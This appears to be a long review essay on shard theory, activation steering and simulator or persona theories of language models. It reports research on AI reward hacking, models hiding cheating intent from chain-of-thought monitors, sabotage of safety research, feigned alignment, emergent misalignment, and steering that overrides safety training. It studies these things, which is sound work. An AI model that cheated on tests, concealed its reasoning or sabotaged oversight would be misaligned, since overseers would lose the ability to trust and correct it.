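Language models now learn many tasks by reinforcement, and some learn reward hacking, or getting reward in ways their developers did not intend. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI described a reasoning model that had learned to make programming tests pass without doing the work, and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. This behaviour could come from a system that wants reward or from a shard that favours passing tests, because passing tests is what came before reward in training. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases in which the model knows that passing the tests will bring no reward.

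Other experiments support the idea that training strengthens the thoughts behind a rewarded action as well as the action. In August 2025 Turner and two colleagues told a model to cheat, threw away every answer in which it did, and trained it on the honest answers without the instruction. The model then cheated more often, apparently because its reasoning in those answers had still been about cheating. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and feign good behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so rewards alone cannot explain the difference. Shard theory can explain it, but the spread of misconduct from programming to sabotage fits less well with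 its idea of influences that are active only in narrow contexts.

Turner has credited himself and Pope with the idea that what a system learns depends on why it took the rewarded action. A commenter replied that, before 2022, researchers had already widely discussed systems that get high reward for the wrong reasons.

In the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor thought the theory described current language models fairly well, since they neither maximise a single goal nor treat reward as their target. The contributor expected more intelligent systems that reflect on their goals to do both by default, which would make the theory a poor guide to the systems that matter most for alignment. Nobody in the discussion offered data for this forecast.

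Chains of thought could help test shard theory by showing which considerations influence a model's decisions and whether reward is among them. But when OpenAI researchers penalised their model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. So a chain of thought that never mentions reward is weak evidence that the model is not pursuing reward, especially if developers have trained the model on what it writes there.

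## How shard theory's researchers moved to steering models

Turner and Pope developed shard theory between February and December 2022. Turner then gave up theoretical work for experiments, and within weeks he found a way to change, with little compute, what a neural network does while it runs. By his account, the technique inspired dozens of papers over the next two years. His research group is still called Team Shard, but few of its later projects were about the theory.

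### Why Turner stopped developing the theory

Turner has explained his decision at least twice. In a reply to Richard Ngo, who had complained that shard theory was not a theory at all, Turner wrote that he had more to say about it but "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. Some readers had told him that everyone already knew these things, or that they had thought of them long ago, but he believed they had not understood him. He also felt that he was failing to convey many of his intuitions.

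His other reason was that theoretical progress had come to seem less important. He had not yet confirmed by experiment one of his basic suspicions, that real systems develop several goals, each active in different situations. He was sick of posting on the forum and decided to get results instead. He was recalling this at least a year later, since his reply mentions LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, which the site held at the end of 2023. He had learned from the review that more people valued the shard theory posts than he had realised.

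Turner gave a second account in October 2024 on his website, where he writes as TurnTrout. He said that AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, that he was emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and that Andrew Critch had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something that other people did not know how to do, then tell them about shard theory when they asked how he had done it.

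None of these reasons is an observation or argument against the theory. The point about unconfirmed suspicions is a criticism of the order in which he worked, since he wrote at length about how shards form and bargain before checking whether a trained network had any.

Turner also thought he and Pope had underestimated how much work it would take to explain their first intuitions, so they never reached the more interesting parts of the theory. He wished he had set out his claims as a list of propositions, which are easier to criticise, and had called shard theory a "frame".

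### How activation steering works

Turner's first experiment in his new career produced the cheese vector, which made a maze-solving network ignore cheese. In January 2023, after seeing it work on only a few mazes, he wrote down a 60 per cent chance that the same technique would be a big deal for language models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the activations, and every layer of the network updates them. GPT-2-XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers per token. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, changed its output like this:

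1. Choose two prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at the same layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a number that sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled vector to the activations at that layer, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

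The new activations are h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h is the activations on the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activations on the two contrasting prompts, and c is the strength.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only two activations per token. "Love" gives 4 and 1, and "Hate" gives 1 and 1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives a steering vector of 3 and 0. At a strength of 5, the vector becomes 15 and 0. If a token in the user's prompt has activations of −6 and 2, adding the vector changes them to 9 and 2.

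Turner's group prompted GPT-2-XL with "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued with an insult. With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The group chose the most striking of three attempts for such demonstrations, so these examples show that steering can work but not how often it does.

The method needs no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the user has to find a suitable layer and strength. The user also needs access to the activations, which companies that sell use of their models generally do not provide.

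### Weddings in GPT-2-XL

The group's most thorough test used a vector for weddings. When they added it at layer 6, where the effect was strongest, more than 90 per cent of the model's completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent normally. The effect declined when they added the vector at later layers.

A model that writes "wedding" at every opportunity might be broken. To check, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on sentences about the wedding and shipping industries. They compared the effect of the steering vector with that of putting the word "weddings" in front of the text.

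| Change to the model | Perplexity on wedding sentences | Perplexity on shipping sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Wedding vector added at layer 16 | 87.5% | 99.4% |
| "weddings" placed before the text | 89.0% | 113.2% |

The vector helped the model predict text about weddings without worsening its predictions on other text, whereas the extra word made it worse at predicting text about shipping. This is good evidence that steering is not equivalent to inserting a word. It does not show that steering is better than a well-written prompt, because a single stray word is a poor way to ask for text about weddings. In a separate test on factual questions, the wedding vector had a negligible effect on the model's answers.

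Steering had a smaller effect on other topics. Turner and colleagues generated 100 completions for each of a range of topics and had another model judge their relevance. Steering raised the share of relevant completions by 5 to 20 per cent on every topic except art.

The group spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French but did not find one. They also could not give it a conditional instruction, such as to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase. A vector made from "Anger" and "Calm" worked, but one made from the same words in lower case had little effect, and the difference in the vectors' sizes did not explain why.

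A later version of the paper added newer models. OPT and Llama 3 are language models from Meta, and the reviews are of films.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Toxicity of the text (lower is better) | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative reviews continued positively | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Negative reviews continued positively | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
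| Positive reviews continued negatively | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% |
| Positive reviews continued negatively | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |

Steering moved every figure in the intended direction, but by very different amounts, and it made the reviews noticeably less fluent. A competing method changed the sentiment of OPT's reviews more often, but reduced their fluency much more. Prompting compared poorly with steering here, and raised OPT's toxicity score from its unsteered level to 0.200.

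### Why steering does not test shard theory

Shard theory gave Turner a reason to expect steering to work. If a network has several goals and its situation determines which are active, its activations should contain information about which goal it is pursuing. Changing the activations should then switch goals on and off without retraining. Turner thought a direction for helpfulness, for example, would probably exist if the theory was true. Turner and colleagues speculated that their method changes which mixture of goals and priorities is active in a model.

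But steering could work without any of that. It needs only linear representation, which means that the network represents a property, such as sentiment, as roughly the same direction in its activations across many texts. A network could represent sentiment this way whether it pursued one fixed goal or had no goals. The wedding vector changed a text's topic, which is not a value. Nobody had trained GPT-2-XL with rewards either, so the experiment could not show how rewards produce values.

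The history of the idea supports this, since researchers reached the technique by several routes, of which shard theory was one. By 2016 researchers had made faces in generated images smile by adding a "smile vector". In 2022 another group coined the term "steering vector" for vectors it found by optimisation, a slower method. While Turner's team was working on GPT-2-XL, a different team independently developed a similar method to make language models more truthful.

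Failures are just as hard to interpret. A steering vector may have no effect because the two prompts differ in the wrong way, because the user chose a bad layer, or because the network represents the property in a more complicated form. Shard theory makes no definite predictions about any of these. Even if the theory is true, a network may have a helpfulness shard that no simple pair of prompts can isolate.

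A test of the theory itself would have to connect a system's rewards to the goals it learns. Team Shard had planned one in 2022, using an agent it had trained to collect coins in the video game CoinRun. The team wanted to place the agent in unfamiliar levels and see whether it pursued only coins or also other things that had accompanied coins in training. The team expected the agent to pursue all of these, and said that pursuing only coins would very nearly falsify the theory. Before finishing the test, the team switched to language models playing text adventures, from which it hoped to learn more.

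### Steering after 2023

Researchers soon made the vectors less dependent on the choice of a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of good and bad examples of a behaviour, such as factual and invented answers, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. When Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its model Claude that was fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner wrote that he wanted credit for foreseeing how important such methods would be.

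Turner's own attempt to use steering in a commercial model went less well. By November 2023 he had joined Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini more truthful. They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to train a vector that made correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and their answers in the prompt raised it by only 4 points.

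After Google upgraded Gemini, the vector still gave a score of 92.6 per cent, up from 75, but examples in the prompt and a light form of fine-tuning now each reached 95 per cent. A team at Google that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with written instructions. Turner and Kurzeja also found that they had reversed the correct answers in another test, which had produced their best evidence that the vector worked beyond TruthfulQA. They ended the project and called the result "largely negative".

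The steering vector improved results about as much as before. The competing methods did better than they had on the older Gemini, because that model had been unusually poor at learning from examples in a prompt. A similar weakness may explain the early results on OPT, where prompting had made performance worse. A steering method that beats prompting on a weak model may do worse than prompting on a model that follows instructions well.

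*Mind the Coherence Gap*, which tested Llama models, similarly found that plain written instructions were about the best method overall. Automatic steering alone lowered the coherence rating by about 0.6 points and still produced too little of the intended behaviour. Combining it with a prompt changed behaviour the most, but also made the text less coherent.

*Steering off Course*, by Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results also vary substantially from one model to the next. The original studies had used only a handful of models. The paper did not test Turner's method, so its evidence about his is indirect.

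In a thesis at the University of Tübingen, Braun (2026) investigated the cause of such unreliability. He found that steering works on average, but its effect varies between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable when the differences in activations between the paired examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give differences of (4, 0) and (4, 1). Their average, (4, 0.5), is close to both. If the differences are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), which lies 45 degrees away from each and may represent neither. This explanation concerns the geometry of the activations and would hold whether or not networks contain shards.

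*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives one argument for continuing to work on steering. Telling a model to be honest might achieve nothing if it is trying to deceive its users, whereas steering acts on its activations directly. But the usual methods need many examples of the model behaving well and badly. If it misbehaves only on rare inputs that nobody has found, researchers have no bad examples to contrast with the good ones.

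*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* raises a further worry, that the range of useful steering strengths may narrow to nothing as models improve. A model recovers from steering that is too weak and answers as it would have anyway, but it loses its abilities when steering is too strong. The author tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by steering them to call a caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl, and by checking their coding at various strengths. Even if the forecast proves right, researchers will learn from it how well models resist interference, but little about where the models' values came from.

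### What Team Shard did next

Turner kept the name Team Shard for the group he mentors at MATS, now with Alex Cloud. The group works on controlling what models learn and do. The table covers its main projects since 2024, including one that Turner did at Google DeepMind.

| Project | What it did | Did it test shard theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting hidden behaviour (winter 2024) | Searched for small changes to a model's early activations that have large effects later, and found some that override safety training | Barely: it shows that models have behaviours that lie dormant, but not how training formed them |
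| Gradient routing (summer 2024) | Controlled which training examples could change which parts of a network | No: the researchers created the separate parts themselves |
| Robust unlearning (winter 2025) | Removed a capability, then trained a fresh network to copy the result, which made the capability harder to restore | No |
| Consistency training (November 2024 to September 2025, Google DeepMind) | Trained a model to answer as if irrelevant parts of a prompt, such as the user's beliefs or special text wrapped round a harmful request, were absent | No: it treats dependence on context as a fault to correct |
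| Hidden reasoning (summer 2025) | Penalised bad answers without looking at the chain of thought, and found that the chain of thought became less revealing anyway | Partly: it concerns which computations a reward strengthens |

Gradient routing looks most like shard theory, since it produces a network whose parts do different jobs. *Gradient Routing* describes an experiment in which the researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits. They sent the digits 0 to 4 through one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 through the other, so that nobody could recover a digit from the wrong half. This took deliberate effort, because a network trained on only some of the digits normally learns a code that also works for the rest. The result shows that developers can build divisions into a network, whereas shard theory claims that ordinary training produces divisions between values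 without anyone intending it.

The project on hidden reasoning comes closer to testing shard theory, because it bears on the theory's account of credit assignment. A model's answer depends on the reasoning it has just written, so rewarding safe-looking answers can also strengthen safe-looking reasoning. But credit assignment is also a standard idea in reinforcement learning, so the result does little to distinguish shard theory from its rivals.

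By 2026 Turner had left Google DeepMind. MATS's *Team Shard* page lists him as an independent researcher working on "training invariants into model behavior", which continues the work on consistency training. Cloud is at Anthropic.

### Pope and the other members

Pope was still explaining and defending the theory when Filan (2023) interviewed him that June, half a year after Turner changed direction. He was also still a doctoral student, whose university research applied language-processing methods to biological data. Turner's two accounts explain only his own decision, so they cannot show whether Pope lost interest, ran out of time or had doubts.

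Most of the people who worked on the GPT-2-XL paper had other employers by the time of its later version. That version lists Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic and Lisa Thiergart at MIRI, where she became a research lead, according to Turner and Cloud. David Udell, who had written introductions to shard theory, is listed as an independent researcher. The original group had dispersed, but this is not evidence that its members had rejected the theory, since a mentoring programme is meant to send people on to other jobs.

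### Whether anyone has called the theory false or confirmed

Readers looking for a verdict on shard theory will soon find Turner's *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*, which is an April Fools' joke. It announces that the model GPT-NeoX-20B has exactly 46 shards, but these are the files into which engineers split a large model so that people can download it.

TurnTrout's serious claims are more modest, though one goes further than the evidence. In a footnote to an index of his posts, he states that Team Shard's later experiments gave strong evidence that AI systems learn a blend of goals, each active in certain situations. He is probably referring to the maze study, which examined one small network and did not rule out a simpler explanation.

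In October 2024 Turner called the theory "broadly correct" and said its interesting parts were unexplored. He conceded that it suits chatbots less naturally than agents, because it is harder to say what the shards of a model like Gemini would be, but he still considered it a productive way to think about language models. He regarded the theory as unfinished, and his comments included no failed prediction that a critic could cite.

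Shard theory lapsed when its main author moved to other work, partly because he thought AI was advancing too fast for theory to be the best use of his time. Other researchers adopted steering in their own work without needing the theory.

Work on the theory may resume. In 2024 Turner hoped to supervise a formal version of it, and the MATS page for 2026 lists this as a possible project for new researchers because "the time seems ripe" for firmer mathematics. They would first have to define a shard precisely, since the theory still lacked such a definition when Chan listed its gaps in December 2022.

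## Simulator theory: its writers dispersed and others took up its ideas

*Simulators* appeared on LessWrong on 2 September 2022. Its author, janus, meant it to open a series about powerful AI trained to predict text, but wrote little of the rest. Other researchers now use the essay's main distinction, between a language model and the characters in the text it produces, to explain why chatbots behave well or badly. Many of them call the characters personas, and some never mention the essay.

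### What the essay claimed

janus wrote about models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token in existing text. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

Suppose the text begins, "Anna wanted to sell the house and Ben wanted to keep it. Anna said". With invented numbers, and whole words instead of tokens, it might continue like this:

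1. The model gives "we" a probability of 30 per cent, "the" 15 per cent, and thousands of other words smaller shares.
2. The program happens to pick "we" and adds it to the text.
3. After forty more rounds, Anna has argued that the roof leaks and that they should sell before winter.
4. The text now reads "Ben replied", and the same model produces his reasons for staying.

Anna and Ben have opposite goals, and each may argue skilfully. The model produced both, so neither goal belongs to it. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator, and Anna and Ben are simulacra. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals but govern people who do.

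Other prompts produce other kinds of behaviour. The model acts like an oracle, an AI built to give true answers, when the prompt is a list of exam questions with correct answers. It works as a translation tool when the prompt is an English sentence followed by "In French:". When the model continues a ship's weather log, the text it produces contains no agent. Alignment theorists had long sorted advanced AI into agents, oracles, tools and a few similar types, but janus argued that none of these describes the model itself.

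The distinction also affects what people can infer from a test. A model may write that people use only a tenth of their brains when it continues a list of popular myths, but correct the myth when it continues a neuroscience textbook. Whether it shows knowledge of the fact therefore depends on the prompt, and a low exam score may only mean that the prompt led it to imitate a poor student.

janus's most general claim was that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal. The agents can also have any level of skill, up to a limit that the model's own ability sets.

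### How prediction differs from training by reward

The essay's argument depends on how training scores predictions. For each token in a training text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose that in a certain kind of text "yes" comes next 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent. Using natural logarithms, a model that assigns 70 and 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61. One that assigns 90 and 10 per cent averages 0.76, and one that rules out "no" receives an infinite penalty the first time "no" appears. The model does best by matching the frequencies, whereas a system pursuing a goal would always choose whichever answer served the goal better.

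During this training the model also never reads its own output. Every text it processes already exists, so it can't make later predictions easier by avoiding difficult passages. janus contrasted this with an image generator trained to fool a second network that looks for fakes. One such generator drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, because hands are difficult to draw convincingly.

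This reasoning holds within a single training run but is weaker across several. People publish text that models have written, and developers train later models on it. One critic argued that if a model's writing spreads well online, later models will therefore produce more like it, even though nobody rewarded it. janus also assumed that training produces a network that only predicts. A network might acquire some other goal while learning to predict, and the essay left open how to test for that.

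ChatGPT came out less than three months after the essay. Like almost every assistant since, it began as a text predictor, called a base model, which developers then trained further by rewarding good answers.

| Claim | Why it fits a base model | What training by reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no preference about how the text turns out | Training scores each token against a finished text | Training scores whole answers, so choosing words for their later effect can pay |
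| The model's probabilities match how often things occur in text | Matching them gives the lowest penalty | Probability shifts towards answers that graders prefer |
| The model's output cannot influence what it reads next in training | It never reads its own output | It reads its own output at every step of an answer |
| The prompt decides which character appears | Many characters fit most prompts | One character, the assistant, appears by default, though some prompts still displace it |

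The essay mentioned training from human feedback only as a question for later posts. Strictly speaking, its claims about goals apply only to base models, and the idea that they also hold for assistants is a further hypothesis.

### janus's review and the writers' later work

janus returned to the essay in LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. By then they thought it mostly said "obvious and uncontroversial things", and that readers who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it. They had formed the ideas about two years before publishing them, and were sometimes frustrated when readers asked them to explain or defend the essay. They had not written much more on LessWrong because they lacked the motivation. If the essay turned out to be their most important contribution, they added, they would have failed abysmally.

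janus said they still endorsed everything they remembered writing, and cited no observation or argument against the theory. Turner had also stopped working on shard theory while still convinced of it, but he thought much of it remained to be explored. janus, however, considered the published part of simulator theory close to common knowledge among people who had used base models a lot. Few people withdraw a claim they consider obvious, so janus's endorsement is weak evidence for anything controversial in the theory.

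janus did think there was more to do. Their list of work they would like to see included a more exact version of the comparison with physics, a study of how simulators might fail in dangerous ways, and an account of how different training methods change a simulator. Other people later did much of the last item, though few of them set out to extend the essay.

janus wrote *Simulators* while at Conjecture, a London company founded that year to work on alignment. In February 2023 its leaders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, proposed a different programme called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow instead of relying on one large opaque model. The same month janus and Nicholas Kees published *Cyborgism*, a plan for alignment researchers to use base models as aids to their own thinking. janus went on to study the personalities of released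 models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, and shared many of their observations on social media.

A second group, Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein and two colleagues, published a long study in 2023 of how to use pure predictors safely. One idea was to give a very capable predictor the opening of an alignment paper from the future and let it write the rest. They warned that the model might predict that a misaligned AI had written the paper, and so produce what such an AI would write. The plan suits a model that only predicts, so it probably lost some of its appeal as companies focused on assistants trained by reward. Hubinger and Jermyn joined Anthropic, and Treutlein led a 2024 paper with Owain Evans, whose group later discovered emergent misalignment.

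Simulator theory's first author thus stopped developing it, but newcomers have since taken it up. In May 2025, *Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025) began a sequence of posts that uses the theory to reconsider the risks from AI, on the grounds that most people treat AI as either a harmless tool or an agent with its own goals.

### Role play in *Nature*

The theory entered the academic literature through the philosophy of language models. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind and Imperial College London, wanted a way to describe chatbots in ordinary psychological terms without attributing human minds to them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature* later that year, proposed treating a chatbot as playing a character. It credited *Simulators* for the more exact form of the idea, in which the model keeps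 many possible characters open at once and each new sentence rules some out.

They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may give answers that are consistent with one another without having picked an object. Suppose its answers so far fit an apple, a plum and a pear. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot may name the apple. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name the pear, which could not happen if it had picked the apple at the start.

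Anyone with a suitable interface can check this prediction. But it would also hold for any program whose only memory is the visible text, so it supports the idea that the model hasn't committed to an object more than it supports the rest of the theory. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot could avoid the problem by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Today's reasoning models have such a monologue, so they can commit to an object before the first question.

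Shanahan and colleagues also suggested how to tell different kinds of false statement apart:

- If a chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary widely when a user generates them again.
- If it plays an honest character but has outdated information, it will repeat the same mistake. A model trained before the 2022 football World Cup will keep naming France as champions.
- If it plays a deceiver, its answers may be stable in one conversation but change with what the listener knows. A crooked car dealer will lie about a car's age only to the buyer who doesn't know it.

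They did not run these tests on a set of models. Their most important prediction was that a chatbot might play the part of an AI that turns on people to save itself, because training text contains many such stories. They warned that this could do real harm if the chatbot had access to email or a bank account.

The paper spread the theory but is limited evidence that the theory convinced outsiders, because two of its three authors, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, had already described language models as generators of branching worlds in 2021. janus called the paper a restatement of the essay's ideas and was surprised that *Nature* had accepted it, because neither the paper nor the essay made the kind of claim academics usually consider substantial.

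### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence for the theory came from researchers who were not trying to test it. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what to do when bored or whom to invite to dinner. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It proposed leading Nazis as dinner guests and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

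Simulator theory offers an explanation. If a model has learned to predict many kinds of author, fine-tuning it on flawed code gives it evidence about which kind is writing. In an invented example, an honest assistant leaves an unmentioned flaw in 2 per cent of its answers, a careless programmer in 30 per cent and a malicious one in 90 per cent.

| Author | Probability at the start | After one flawed answer | After three |
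|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 98.0% | 68.5% | 0.2% |
| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Malicious programmer | 0.5% | 15.7% | 89.8% |

A malicious programmer is likely to be unpleasant in other ways too, which would account for the dinner guests. But if the user asks for flawed code to teach a security class, an honest assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the answers would not make malice more probable. Betley's group tested a close version of this. They kept the flawed code but had users request it for a class, and the misalignment nearly disappeared.

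By this calculation, three examples would make it almost certain that the author is malicious, yet after 6,000 examples about four fifths of GPT-4o's answers were still not misaligned. A supporter can reply that fine-tuning only partly replaces the old assistant, that malicious people often behave normally, or that some harmless authors, such as teachers preparing exercises, also write such code. These replies are plausible, but together they would fit almost any rate. The theory explains why misalignment spread and why the classroom requests prevented it, but not why the rate was about 20 per cent.

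No one used the theory to predict the result, either. One supporter, who has called the theory thoroughly vindicated, talked to two of the researchers involved. They had read *Simulators*, but it had not guided their experiments, and the supporter says their papers did not cite it. The supporter finds the evidence more convincing because nobody was looking for confirmation, but admits that adherents of the theory could have run the experiment at least a year earlier and did not. By Lakatos's standard, a theory gets more credit for predicting a surprising result than for explaining one afterwards.

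### Looking for characters inside the models

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, researchers should find traces of that character inside the model, and the model should have learned it from ordinary text. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such traces in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break another network's activations into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Several features were more active in the misaligned versions. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the text used to train base models. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it.

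This is better evidence than the original result, which could have come from fine-tuning creating new machinery for bad behaviour with no link to any character in the training text. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in reasoning models through reinforcement learning, so the effect is not limited to models trained to copy sample answers. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, puts an idea close to janus's in more familiar words, explaining that models can start to act like different "personas", or types of people, depending on the content of their training.

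*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

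The highest rate was 62 per cent, so other features or models responded less. The search of web documents shows which texts are associated with a feature, but not that those texts created it. To show that, someone would have to train a model on data without the villains and see whether the feature still formed.

Two further studies complicate the idea that a model switches from one character to another. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most in misaligned models. Reactivating some of them made the models behave well again. But weakening many of the most effective ones in a normal model did little to make it misaligned, so a model can evidently lose part of its helpful character without acquiring a malicious one.

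Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that the misalignment is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They could predict some of this variation from the model's activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning, even in the version trained only on prediction. This fits the claim that the behaviour comes from what a model learned earlier. The variation fits less well with the idea that a single villainous character takes over, though a mixture of characters could produce it.

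### Anthropic's persona selection model

The fullest revival of the theory came from Anthropic in February 2026. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argued that a model learns to simulate many characters during its training on prediction, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They claimed no originality, and listed the paper by Shanahan's group, the 2023 study led by Hubinger and *Simulators* among their predecessors. Hubinger and Team Shard's Alex Cloud commented on a draft.

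Marks and colleagues went further than janus in extending the idea from base models to finished assistants. They recommend that developers consider what kind of person would give the answer in each training example. A company that wants its assistant to keep instructions confidential could train it either to deny having any or to say that it cannot reveal them. Both answers keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

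Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues give is behaviour that nobody seems to have rewarded. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin a reply as if it had a secret goal to hide, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned AI's goal. Marks and colleagues thought it extremely implausible that Claude's training had encouraged this answer. It supports the warning by Shanahan's group that chatbots would draw on stories about dangerous machines, though the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal and the model added only what the goal was.

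In 2026, Tice and colleagues tested the same idea more directly by changing how often the text used in the first stage of training described badly behaved or well-behaved AI. The finished assistant behaved worse when the text contained more bad examples and better when it contained more good ones. Because the researchers altered the text themselves, their experiment shows that such descriptions influence an assistant's behaviour, which studies of existing models cannot establish.

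Other evidence comes from a direction in several models' activations that tracks how much the model behaves like an assistant. Lu and colleagues found the same direction in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When they steered the assistant versions away from it, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. The assistant's character therefore appears to build on something already present in the models before they were trained to be assistants.

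Marks and colleagues also discussed behaviour that does not look like any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Some near-gibberish strings make models comply with harmful requests, although no sensible person would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues suggested that in such cases the model is still trying to portray the assistant but does it badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions.

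That may be right, but if lifelike behaviour shows the character and bizarre behaviour shows a poor performance of it, neither can count against the theory. To avoid this, its supporters would need to say in advance which failures come from lack of ability. They could then predict, for instance, that models will contradict themselves less as they become more capable.

### Does the theory predict anything?

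Several readers had made a similar complaint about the original essay. One reviewer pointed out that it explains little to say GPT-4 made a remark because it was simulating someone who would make it. Another thought the essay's central thesis was wrong because nothing in the training objective requires a model to work by simulating whatever produced the text.

That second reviewer gave the example of a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but practically impossible to turn back into it. An author who already has the text can easily write a document that gives the hash first and the text afterwards. A model that predicts the document from left to right has to work out the text from the hash, and imitating the author's thinking will not help. Predicting a document can therefore be much harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky had also argued in 2023.

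Defenders answered that the essay describes the text, not the network's internal workings. In their view, the string of words is the simulation, the model supplies the rule for extending it, and the network may compute each word by any method. This answers the objection about the hash but makes the theory's claim more modest. The reviewer replied that almost any system that works step by step is a simulator in this sense, including AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves.

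Given the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero will continue with the strongest moves it can find, whereas a base model that has learned enough about chess games should continue more like Carlsen. If the first twenty moves were poor, the base model should continue more like a beginner. One defender turned this into a general rule for predicting a base model, which is to work out what most probably produced the text so far and ask what that source would write next. The rule is only approximate, since a model cannot reproduce a source more capable than itself, but it makes predictions that could easily have turned out wrong.

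Critics also blamed the theory for some bad forecasts. Some readers had concluded that language models could never exceed human ability because they only simulate people. Models have since exceeded human ability on many tasks. janus had rejected that inference in the essay itself, arguing that a system trained on many people's records can learn patterns that none of those people knew. The failed forecasts therefore refute a common reading of the theory but not the essay's own claims.

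One reviewer proposed another refutation, citing an experiment in which models trained on statements like "A is B" failed to learn that B is A. The reviewer argued that a model containing intelligent characters should manage such a simple step. But the essay did not claim that hidden minds inside the network supervise what it learns. Another reader added that people have the same trouble, since they often understand a foreign word more easily than they can recall it.

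### Models trained by reinforcement

A more serious difficulty is that the division between simulator and characters may not survive reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that it might start to break down. If a company rewards a model for winning negotiations, the model may acquire habits that help it win, whichever character it is playing. Reinforcement learning can produce agents without any characters to draw on, since networks that began with random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess without imitating human games.

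Marks and colleagues treated this as an open question. On one view, the network is like an operating system that the assistant runs on, and only the assistant has goals. On the opposite view, the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. On an intermediate view, training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters.

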